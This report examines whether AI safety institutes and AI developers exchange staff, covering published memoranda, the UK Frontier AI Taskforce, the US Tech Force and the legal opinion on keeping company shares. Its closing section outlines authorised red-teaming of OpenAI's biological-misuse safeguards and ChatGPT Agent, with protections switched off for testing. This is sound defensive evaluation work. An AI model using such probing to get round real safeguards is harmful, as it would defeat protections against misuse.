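Britain signed memoranda with three leading developers in 2025. In February, DSIT and Anthropic agreed in their *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) to continue the company's research with AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. In July, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and of joint work on safety research and safeguards. OpenAI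 might also hold workshops on AI skills for the public sector. Neither memorandum provides for either side to lend staff.

The agreement with Google DeepMind, published in December and valid for three years, comes closer to providing for secondments. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that the company "may offer engineering expertise and other support" to government departments and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector. This wording would allow engineers either to work in a ministry for months or to answer questions from their own offices.

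However, the offer appears in the memorandum's section on public services, where the company and Google Cloud also plan to explore a version of Google's Gemini models for government departments. Engineers who came under this clause would be helping ministries to use AI, quite possibly their employer's, rather than helping AISI to look for dangers in it.

In its agreement with UK AISI, Google DeepMind promises priority technical access to its most advanced models, joint research, and a fuller exchange of technical information, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum, which adds shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and "dedicated work between our teams". The first subjects are AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model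 writes out before it answers. Such projects can bring researchers into close contact over a long period, but each researcher keeps the same employer and manager.

The American agreements have a similar emphasis. In August 2024 the institute that became CAISI signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after their release, and joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement does not mention staff, but it is only a summary, and the memoranda may contain more. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026 also provide for testing, and could also include unpublished terms on staff.

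Anthropic has made agreements with two other governments. Its April 2026 memorandum with Australia includes "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security bodies, including the country's new institute (Australian Government, 2026). The stated purpose is a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, so the phrase most naturally means briefings and joint work. In October 2025, the company agreed with Japan's institute to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods. The official summary, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), does not mention staff.

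Developers have thus promised governments access to models, information and joint research, but not staff. Secondments may still have taken place in Britain, where a ministry can borrow an engineer without a memorandum by using the civil service's standard agreement. The company, the ministry and the engineer could sign it without telling anyone. In the United States, CAISI has no general scheme for borrowing company staff, so the lack of a clause is probably stronger evidence that no secondments have taken place.

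Under a British plan from October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million between them in "resources" for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Resources could mean money, computing power, free use of models or staff time. If the companies place their own researchers in the laboratory, this would test secondments in a field where governments and developers each have knowledge that the other lacks.

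### The Frontier AI Taskforce

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the British government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. Several of its first researchers were well-known academics, but its own account gives evidence of secondment for only two people.

In its first progress report, in September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang "will join us on secondment". They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology, and were to help design evaluations of the social effects of AI models. This is better evidence of a secondment than anything in the agreements between institutes, because the Taskforce named the people, their employer and their task, but it doesn't confirm that they arrived. As co-founders, they also had more reason than most secondees to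 expect that they could return to their jobs.

Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director and kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, a notice from his college, Christ Church, introduced him as its tutorial fellow in computer science. Keeping his post is consistent with a secondment, but also with a part-time government job taken with the university's permission. The Taskforce did not call him a secondee, and we cannot classify the arrangement without knowing whether Oxford and the ministry had an agreement about him.

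Accounts of David Krueger's role in the Taskforce differ, but none describes a secondment. The Taskforce wrote that Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, would be "working with" it while it planned its research before the AI summit that November. Computer Weekly called the role consultative. In the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger described himself as "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce". He may have begun as an adviser and taken on more later.

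Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate in April 2023 to join the ministry. When Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June, Rajkumar was the only researcher there with experience of the most advanced AI. This resembled a leave of absence, since a student who pauses a degree can normally return to it, but no employer was lending him to the ministry.

The Taskforce then grew quickly, measuring its progress in years of collective experience with advanced AI. The total rose from Rajkumar's three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks. The new researchers had experience from organisations such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, but it is unclear from this description whether any of them still had a job to go back to. Seven weeks later, in its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce claimed 150 years of experience. It had "recruited" Jade Leung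 from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, from the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

The Taskforce also worked with outside organisations without borrowing their employees. One was Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, was to lead the firm's work for the Taskforce. The Taskforce listed this partnership alongside the one with the Collective Intelligence Project, but used the word "secondment" only for Siddarth and Huang. It seems to have chosen the word carefully, which makes it less likely that the others were also secondees.

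The early British team therefore recruited people who had worked at AI developers, but those it named had already left those companies or left them to join. Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had stayed for almost three years after the Taskforce recruited her, whereas a British secondment would normally have ended after two.

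### Promises and recorded moves

The table shows the wording of each agreement next to the names or numbers of people given in the published documents. It also includes Asiya Khan, a Plymouth academic who came to AISI through the science ministry's fellowship.

| Agreement or scheme | Wording on staff | Direction | Evidence of an actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes, April 2024 | "explore personnel exchanges" | Both ways | Nobody named |
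| UK and Canada, May 2024 | Measures to facilitate "professional exchanges and secondments" | Both ways | Nobody named |
| UK and US Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | "exchanging talent between the Institutes" | Both ways | Nobody named; US suspended the deal in December 2025 |
| UK and Canada renewal, October 2026 | "exploring staff exchanges" | Both ways | Nobody named |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | None in the overview | None | Nobody named |
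| US and Japan, October 2025 | None | None | Nobody named |
| US and South Korea, October 2025 | "personnel exchanges" in science generally | Both ways | Nobody named |
| UK with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | None on lending staff | None | Nobody named |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "may offer engineering expertise" | Developer to ministries, for public services | Nobody named |
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | None in the announcement | None | Nobody named |
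| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | "technical exchanges" | Unspecified | Nobody named |
| Japan's institute and Anthropic, October 2025 | None in the summary | None | Nobody named |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | "join us on secondment" | Non-profit to government | Two people named in advance |
| DSIT fellowship | Part-time secondment | University to AISI | Asiya Khan |
| Secretariat of Japan's institute, August 2025 | "many seconded personnel" | Ministries and companies to institute | Institute confirms it, without names or a number |

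Some secondments may have taken place without a public record. Governments publish a memorandum when they sign it, before anyone could have moved, and they rarely issue a press release when an evaluator spends six months abroad. A move is more likely to appear in an annual report, an answer to a parliamentary question, a job notice or the affiliations listed on a research paper. Institutes that work with intelligence agencies also have reasons to keep their staff's names private.

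The evidence against a regular exchange is strongest for Britain and Canada, because the two governments returned to the subject after more than two years and were still only exploring it. The promise of exchanges between Britain and the United States grew firmer and then lost its political backing. There is very little evidence either way on secondments of company engineers to AISI.

There are also practical reasons to expect few exchanges. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset, and losing one good evaluator would affect a smaller institute much more. Institutes can also share some of their methods without sending anyone. Several already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software.

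Secondments can leave little trace in an institute's documents. Japan's AI safety institute had many secondees in 2025, but its presentation that August mentioned them in only half a sentence, and the updated version a year later did not mention them.

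## Can AI company staff work for government and keep their company shares?

CAISI has no general scheme for borrowing engineers from AI developers, but a developer can give an engineer unpaid leave to take a fixed-term federal job. This used to be legally risky because of the engineer's shares. Technology companies pay their staff partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that vest, or are handed over, in instalments while the person stays employed. It is a crime for federal officials to accept pay from a company for their government work, and it was unclear whether shares that vested during a government job counted as such pay. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that they generally do not, but its reasoning fits ordinary employees of large listed companies and is much less secure for the researchers an AI institute would most like to borrow.

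### The US Tech Force

The question arose because of the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, launched in December 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025), OPM wanted to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years on salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. It also wanted some engineering managers to take leave from partner companies, work as full-time government employees without having to sell their shares, and then return to their old jobs.

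The Tech Force is mainly a scheme to modernise the government's technology. LawAI's *US Tech Force* gives examples ranging from financial infrastructure at the Treasury to advanced programmes at the defence department. In its launch statement, OPM did not mention testing AI models for dangers, but it listed the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, among the participating departments. The programme could therefore in principle send someone to CAISI.

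OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the developers that signed up to Tech Force at the start. Google joined through Google Public Sector, which sells its services to governments. Anthropic was not on the list. By June 2026 the partners also included Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. The partners train recruits, nominate their own employees for temporary government service, and help people find industry jobs after they finish their terms.

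Tech Force managers are formally on leave from their companies, because the government employs and pays them. But their companies made an arrangement with the government and nominated them, so the scheme is close to a secondment.

### How many managers have started

Hiring was slow. By late May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said three or four managers from companies were then going through the entry process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kevin Hennecken, the programme's director, expected the first manager to start at OPM the following week and said "15 plus" were in the pipeline. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that he would not name the first manager's company.

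That first manager had started at OPM by the time of a June conference, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Alder (2026) reported in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* that by mid-November the programme had about 500 engineers at work, half its goal. Kupor gave no separate figure for managers on company leave.

Public evidence therefore confirms only one such manager, at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). There are probably more by now, since others were already being processed in May, but it is unclear how many of the 15 or so in the pipeline have arrived. There is no evidence that any of them has worked on AI safety or tested AI models. Kupor planned to have Tech Force recruits at OPM look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, and the first manager may be supervising work of that kind.

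The programme could still move closer to CAISI's field. In June, President Trump's executive order on AI security gave the programme 60 days to expand its routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists, and a national security memorandum directed OPM to speed up the hiring of AI talent. Most of the cybersecurity specialists would presumably defend government systems rather than test what new models can attack.

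OPM is also interested in sending officials to companies. Hennecken said that companies in NASA Force, the programme's branch for the space agency, wanted exchanges in both directions. NASA staff could already spend time at companies such as Boeing, but to his knowledge only for a week or two, which he thought was too short to understand an organisation well. OPM's plans for sending officials to companies were at an early stage.

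### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone other than the United States to pay a federal official for official work. This includes "any contribution to or supplementation of salary", so a company cannot lawfully top up the pay of an engineer who has gone to work for an agency. Both the company and the engineer can face a fine or imprisonment. The rule is meant to stop officials from having divided loyalties. Section 208 bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest.

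Kupor, a former venture capitalist, called section 209 an "existential challenge" for the Tech Force. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he wrote that almost anyone the government wanted from industry would have substantial deferred pay, that forfeiting it was unworkable, and that restructuring it would be complex.

In January 2026, OPM asked for advice from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch. The office answered orally on 4 February and in writing on 3 March. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) breaks the offence into four parts: a federal official receives a salary or supplement, from a source other than the United States, as compensation for government service. OPM accepted that vesting shares met every part except the last, so the only dispute was whether the shares were compensation for government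 service.

A payment counts as compensation for government service only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between the two. It isn't enough that the person is paid while working for the government, or that the payment has some connection with the job. The lawyers also relied on *Crandon v. United States* (1990), in which the Supreme Court warned against reading section 209 so broadly that it would keep qualified people out of government.

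### A worked example

The lawyers considered a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large listed technology company with varied businesses and customers. In December 2024 Company A awarded her RSUs that would vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, on the sole condition that she remained an employee. In January 2026 she took unpaid leave and began a 12-month job at a federal agency that had contracts with Company A. Her shares kept vesting because she was still formally an employee.

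The opinion gives no quantities, so suppose the award was 1,200 RSUs and the share price stays at $200. One hundred RSUs vest each quarter, starting in March 2025.

| Period | RSUs that vest | Value at $200 a share | Change in value if the price moves by $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the posting | 400 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| 2026, during the posting | 400 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| 2027, after her return | 400 | $80,000 | $8,000 |

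When she starts at the agency, she has 800 unvested RSUs worth $160,000, about a year's Tech Force salary. If she had to resign from Company A to take the job, she would lose them all. If she takes leave instead, she loses nothing and receives 400 shares during the year.

In this example, she also has a financial stake in Company A's share price. If the price moves by $20, the value of her 800 unvested RSUs changes by $16,000, half of it from shares she will receive only after leaving government. If she has also kept the 400 shares that vested in 2025, as Tech Force rules allow, the total is $24,000. This stake is not decisive under section 209, which concerns the reason for a payment. The lawyers treated the resulting conflict of interest as an issue under section 208 and assumed that she would stay out of any matter affecting Company A.

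There was reason to doubt that this was legal, because Company A gives her $80,000 in shares during 2026, on top of her government salary, while she does no work for the company. The lawyers answered that she had "earned" the RSUs by December 2024, before anyone discussed a government job, and that the company was only counting her year away as a year of employment.

The lawyers compared this with their 1976 advice on White House Fellows, who leave their employers to spend a year in government. A company could count that year towards a fellow's seniority, even if this led to longer holidays later, but it could not ordinarily credit the fellow with several weeks of paid holiday earned during the fellowship. RSUs resemble both cases. The company promised them beforehand, but they also reward staying, because the employee would forfeit any instalments that had not vested when she resigned. The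 lawyers considered them permissible but called this "a closer question" than seniority.

### The six factors

The Office of Legal Counsel weighs six factors to decide whether a payment is linked to government service. The first is whether the company has substantial dealings with the agency. Company A's contract could be a problem if the agency were small and the contract took up much of the agency's money, or if Company A depended on the income. Neither seemed likely for a large company with varied customers. The lawyers saw no sign of an improper link in an earlier case, where the payer was one of the agency's 3,000 contractors and not among the 100 largest.

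The second factor is whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf. OPM said that Tech Force staff would work on separate technology projects at GS-14, a high grade on the general federal pay scale, and would not make policy. The lawyers also assumed that the employee would step aside from matters affecting Company A. This largely removed the concern about her influence, which made the company's dealings with the agency matter less too. Kupor later promised that company staff would not make decisions about government purchases either, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026).

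The third factor is whether the company has said it intends to pay for government service. Tech Force partners were to confirm they had no such intention. The lawyers gave this little weight, since hardly any company would say otherwise. They would also accept a "civic leave" policy designed for public service if the company explained it as a way to let staff serve the public good. They had accepted a similar explanation from Stanford University, whose staff kept a mortgage benefit while on leave for government work.

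The three remaining factors test whether the company's behaviour matches what it says. One is whether people who don't work for the government receive the same benefit. The best evidence is that employees' RSUs kept vesting when the company let them take leave for other jobs, such as teaching or working at a start-up. Medical or parental leave counts for less because the law often requires it. A company that granted leave only for personal reasons and government service would still show some preference for government service, but the lawyers decided that this would not be decisive. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, had questioned whether personal leave should count at all.

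Another factor is whether the payment depends on government service. Company A had set the number of RSUs and their vesting dates in December 2024, and the same shares would have vested if she had stayed at the company. The lawyers saw no separate problem as long as the company grants leave on equal terms.

The last factor is any other circumstance that suggests why the company is paying. Companies commonly use RSUs to keep staff, which gives Company A a motive unrelated to the agency. Its partnership with the Tech Force was harder to assess, because the lawyers knew of no earlier opinion of their own about a company that directly helped its employee into a paid government job while still providing her with a benefit. They found nothing illegal in the partnership itself, so long as the employee made her own choice to go and the company did not use its nomination to decide who should receive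 extra shares.

### The conditions

A company that wants to rely on the opinion should make any discretionary award of RSUs before it starts deciding whom to nominate. Suppose a developer chose an engineer for the Tech Force in March, gave her a special award in April and nominated her in May. The award would look very much like payment for going, even if it was meant to recognise her earlier work. The lawyers would not say how they would treat a purely discretionary award made shortly after a nomination, and they thought one made just before it raised a similar problem.

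New awards during the posting are also risky because in some circumstances they could create the forbidden link. Existing awards can continue to vest on their original terms, but after two years in government, an engineer might have few unvested RSUs left, while colleagues who stayed at the company have received two more annual awards. The opinion doesn't let the company make up for everything she misses.

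The terms of leave must also be the same for government work as for other work. Under the civic leave policy that OPM described, employees would keep company health insurance for up to 13 months. The lawyers warned that this could be a problem if employees who took leave for other jobs did not get the same coverage. In 1976 they had declined to approve an Exxon policy that calculated leave pay differently for government and non-government work. A developer could therefore break the law by offering especially generous leave terms to encourage public service.

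Finally, OPM asked the lawyers to assume that recusal works, so they did not examine whether an agency could keep a particular employee away from everything that affected her company.

Kupor points out that the opinion binds the executive branch, which gives agencies and companies a good deal of assurance. It does not bind the courts, and a later administration could withdraw it, although it would be hard to prosecute someone who had relied on it in good faith. The opinion approves the arrangement only "as a facial matter", meaning in general and on the assumed facts. Whether a particular person's RSUs are lawful depends on the award and the company's actual leave practice.

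### Why an AI developer is a harder case

The opinion is not limited to the Tech Force or to technology companies. In a footnote that Kupor urged readers to look at, the lawyers wrote that the same conclusions could apply to others in a similar position. CAISI could therefore rely on the same reasoning to hire a developer's engineer for a fixed term outside the programme, but it is unclear whether the engineer, the developer and CAISI would be similar enough to the opinion's examples.

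Company A resembles Microsoft or Google more than a company whose main business is AI models. The opinion expressly left out start-ups, which may use RSUs to save cash rather than to retain staff and often have less settled leave policies. A young developer may never have let anyone take a year off to work elsewhere, so it could not offer the best evidence that its leave isn't a disguised payment for government service. The company's youth does not make the arrangement illegal, but the engineer would have a written policy with little past practice to support it.

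Company A's RSUs vested on continued employment alone, but private companies often also require an event such as a sale of the company or a stock market listing before staff receive their shares. An engineer with such RSUs would have a financial interest in whether that event happened. The lawyers did not consider this kind of award.

The opinion also fits senior people poorly. OPM told the lawyers that the typical Tech Force recruit would be young, relatively inexperienced and probably on a standard pay package. That describes the early-career engineers, but OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* explains that the people expected to keep RSUs are managers on leave from partner companies, which offer them to lead those engineers. Some managers at a large company have standard packages, but the lawyers excluded the more complicated packages of top executives from their analysis.

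The few researchers who know how to train the largest models are not usually top executives, but their pay may be set just as individually. A developer that negotiates an award to stop a rival from hiring a researcher is exercising the kind of discretion that made the lawyers cautious. The award could still be lawful if it came well before any talk of government work. If the company makes such awards often, though, it may be hard to find one that is clearly separate in time from the nomination.

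The amounts would also be much larger than in the example above. A researcher with $4 million in unvested shares and a government salary of $200,000 would gain or lose $400,000, or two years' government pay, if the share price changed by 10 per cent. The reasoning under section 209 does not depend on the size of an award that was made in the ordinary way, but a larger stake makes recusal more important.

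CAISI itself is the biggest problem, because it is small and deals mainly with the few developers whose models it tests. That is a pattern of dealings even if no money changes hands. The Office of Legal Counsel judged Company A's relationship with the agency in that case by the company's contracts, and reasoned that one contractor among many would rarely matter. It suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might, as a precaution, refuse its staff leave to work there, but did not think the law required this if the other factors were favourable.

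Recusal would also rule out more of an employee's work at CAISI. A software manager at the tax agency can avoid contracts with her company and still do nearly all of her job. An engineer on leave from OpenAI who joined CAISI would have to avoid tests of OpenAI's models, and perhaps of its competitors' models. She might still build general testing tools or help assess the security of government systems. If CAISI could not find her enough of this work, it would either lose much of the benefit of hiring her or weaken an assumption on which her legal right to keep her shares depends.

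The opinion is probably sufficient for a mid-level engineer from a large company whose RSUs were awarded on the usual schedule and who would work on general methods. A leading researcher at a specialised developer who would test new models could not safely rely on it without advice about their particular case. The Office of Legal Counsel says that it cannot ordinarily investigate individual facts, so that advice would most likely come from the agency's own ethics lawyers.

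### When a company pays for the placement

The government can also avoid the problem with RSUs by paying nothing, because Section 209 has an exception for people who serve without government pay. In a 1986 letter, the Justice Department dealt with an Executive Exchange Program in which companies nominated employees for one-year government posts and paid them throughout. The employees served as special government employees, a category for temporary staff, and received no federal salary.

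A company may not supplement an official's federal salary, even slightly, in return for government service, but under the exception it may pay the whole salary of someone who receives nothing from the government. If the rule is meant to prevent divided loyalties, the second arrangement looks worse, since only the company is paying the official. An agency also needs legal authority to accept unpaid staff, so CAISI could not simply tell an engineer to forgo her salary.

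Congress has also allowed companies to keep paying staff they send on the defence department's talent exchange, so an engineer's RSUs could keep vesting along with the rest of her pay. In the Tech Force, by contrast, the government pays for the year's work and the company still provides the shares it had already promised. The engineer therefore depends less on the company during the posting, but this costs the agency up to $200,000 a year.

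Section 209 does not apply in Britain, so a developer could second an engineer to AISI, keep her on its payroll and let her shares vest. AISI would have to treat the shares as a conflict of interest, but would not first have to establish that she could legally receive them.

Meta has funded an open-source AI fellowship in the UK government. A company can fund a fellowship without sending its own staff, and a fellow with no Meta shares and no job there to return to would have much less personal reason to favour the company than an engineer on leave from it. Meta could still benefit, because it has released models that anyone can download and adapt, and ministries that learn to build on open models may use Meta's. Fellows recruited from outside Meta can bring technical skill into government, but they would lack the inside knowledge that makes a secondee from a leading developer valuable.

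## What knowledge does a secondee carry that documents and joint testing do not?

A secondee can pick up skill and judgement that the people who have them could not fully write down. Research on such tacit knowledge suggests that it matters greatly in technical work and that people pass it on mainly through personal contact. Visits, telephone calls and joint projects also involve personal contact, so this research supports secondments less strongly than it first appears to. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside testers deep access to their systems without any known exchange of staff, so a secondment is worth arranging only if it offers something that such access does not.

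### The laser that nobody could build from instructions

The best-known evidence comes from physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. It became known as the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. The difficulty was to pass an electrical discharge evenly through the gas without it collapsing into an arc, which the laboratory did with very short pulses fired across the laser's axis. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

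The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

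Some authors left things out on purpose. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that you had done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other gaps were accidental, because the builders did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. It took one of the Canadians long experience to see that another laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant.

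The most expensive misunderstanding was about the electrodes. The laboratory that had designed them supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American team built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

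Everyone who succeeded in building the laser had learned from a laboratory that already had a working one. Twice, people described trying and failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Any scheme that relies on briefings from liaison staff could have the same problem, because an official who has read everything about how a developer tests its models may still be unable to teach an evaluator to do it.

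Collins traced 12 transfers of know-how between laboratories. Four involved longer stays at the source laboratory, as visiting fellowships, student placements or periods of work, which look a lot like secondments. The other eight relied on visits and calls. Personal contact therefore seems to have been essential, though it did not have to involve a long stay. Collins did not measure whether longer stays helped laboratories learn faster.

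His interviews do suggest one advantage of staying longer. The laboratories competed with one another, and although none reported being turned away outright, hosts kept secrets by showing visitors only part of the apparatus or by answering questions without volunteering anything. A visitor who did not know that the transformer mattered would not ask about it, but someone who worked in the laboratory for months would have more chances to notice that it mattered.

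Collins chose the laser case as an illustration, and he thought it was probably unusually favourable to his argument because the field was new and the work was experimental. Instructions can also improve. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a special tool, though the American team that tried to follow it began by telephoning the authors. Collins (2001) described a similar case, in which Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. He suggested that slightly fuller experimental reports would help.

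Some knowledge thus looks tacit only because nobody has yet thought, or wanted, to write it down. The rest is closer to what Collins meant when he compared science to "learning a language or culture" in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People can learn a language from books and weekly lessons, but most learn it better by living among its speakers.

### Measuring whether knowledge moves with people

Economists have studied the same question on a larger scale, mostly with patents. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so a rise in one company's citations of another's work can be a sign that knowledge has moved. Selection makes this sign hard to interpret, because a company that hires a battery engineer has probably already decided to work on batteries and would have made more use of her earlier inventions even without hiring her.

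Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, matched patents that inventors had obtained before changing employers with similar control patents, and compared how often the hiring company cited each group before and after the move. On average, hiring an inventor increased the company's use of her earlier inventions by about 219 per cent. But almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own ideas. Her share remained high for a surprisingly long time, so her colleagues learned from her more slowly than one might hope.

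If the same is true of AI evaluation, the direction of a secondment matters a lot. When a developer's engineer goes home after a year at AISI, the institute loses any skill that only she had. An AISI evaluator who spends a year at a developer brings her new skill back, and the institute keeps it for as long as she stays.

Singh and Agrawal's study reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, since a company may change direction at the same time as it hires. The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists, which began in 1933, provides a cleaner test because many of them went to the United States for reasons unrelated to American companies' research plans. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent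 in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have been drawn to fields that were already growing in America, they repeated the analysis using the fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they reached America. They still found a substantial increase.

The émigrés had this effect mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields, and did not make established American inventors more productive. Attracting new researchers to a field takes years, which a secondee does not have.

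*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) tracks citations of the earlier work of 9,483 elite life scientists, some of whom changed institutions. After a scientist moved, academics near the old institution cited the scientist's earlier articles almost as often as before, but local patents cited the work less. Academics near the new institution cited it markedly more. Published science seems to stay in use where a scientist used to work, while its practical application seems to depend more on having the scientist nearby. Testing AI models is closer to practical application than to published science.

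All three studies suggest that people take knowledge with them when they move. But the studies cover permanent moves, and they count patents and citations, which record ideas that someone has already written down. None of them measures what an evaluator learns during a year's secondment.

### What could move in each direction

The table lists the kinds of knowledge that governments and developers might want from each other, with the simplest channel that could plausibly carry each. The choices of channel are judgements based on the evidence in this section and on how each kind of work is done. Nobody appears to have tested them directly.

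| Knowledge | Held by | Simplest channel likely to work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models are trained | Developers | A document for the facts, a person for the judgement | Companies could write down most of the facts but guard them closely |
| How tests under-measure ability | Developers | A joint project for one test, a person for the general skill | Much of the skill comes from trial and error |
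| How internal safety decisions are made | Developers | Documents and interviews for past decisions, a person for current ones | Records contain only the reasons that somebody chose to write down |
| Threat assessments | Governments | A document | Analysts already write them for readers who were not involved |
| Weapons expertise | Governments | A joint project, or a person if questions arise every week | Judging whether a recipe would work takes experience |
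| Expertise in cyber attack | Governments | A joint project | CAISI and OpenAI have already shared it this way |
| Test methods | Governments | Documents and software, with some help | Institutes already share evaluation software |

Few of these cases clearly call for a secondee. Reading a threat assessment requires a security clearance, meaning official permission to see classified information, but it does not require the assessment's author to work alongside the reader. Training methods are a harder case. A developer could describe a model's size, data and training stages in a few pages, but does not want to. A seconded evaluator might learn these details in the relevant meetings, but the developer would have the same reasons to keep her out of those meetings as it has to withhold a written description.

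Skill in finding out what a model can do may be a better candidate for knowledge that a secondee carries but documents and joint testing do not. An experienced evaluator recognises the signs of a bad test, and developers' staff get extra practice on versions that the company never releases.

For safety decisions, too, a secondee's advantage would be hearing objections that were never written down. Access to the files can be enough for decisions that a company has already taken and recorded. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a risk report that described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but called a speed-up above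 two "plausible". A reader of the public report would have missed how close to two the company thought it was, but an outside evaluator discovered this by reading another document.

Expertise in weapons passes from governments to developers. Collins's 2001 article listed nuclear weapons development among the activities in which researchers had found tacit knowledge to be important. A secondment makes sense if a developer needs a government chemist's judgement several times a week, though a weekly call would do if the questions can wait.

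### Joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

Governments have used joint testing more than any other alternative to secondment. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the US and UK institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is detailed enough to show what kinds of knowledge the company and the institutes shared.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and the August release of the GPT-5 model. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with certain protections removed. The testers could also read the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous use. During the tests, OpenAI switched off some defences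 so that AISI could examine one part of the system at a time, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and AISI would test it again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and further trained some of its monitoring models. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

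CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was shorter and needed a different mix of skills. Its team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later tested the released version. The team found two new security flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis that combined expertise in ordinary computer security and AI agents, it found that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

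A less skilled team might well have stopped at its first conclusion and reported two harmless faults. OpenAI described the institutes' expertise in AI and national security as "critical" to the results. These are a company's own accounts of a partnership it wants to present well, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the most important point about access, which is that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute's testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

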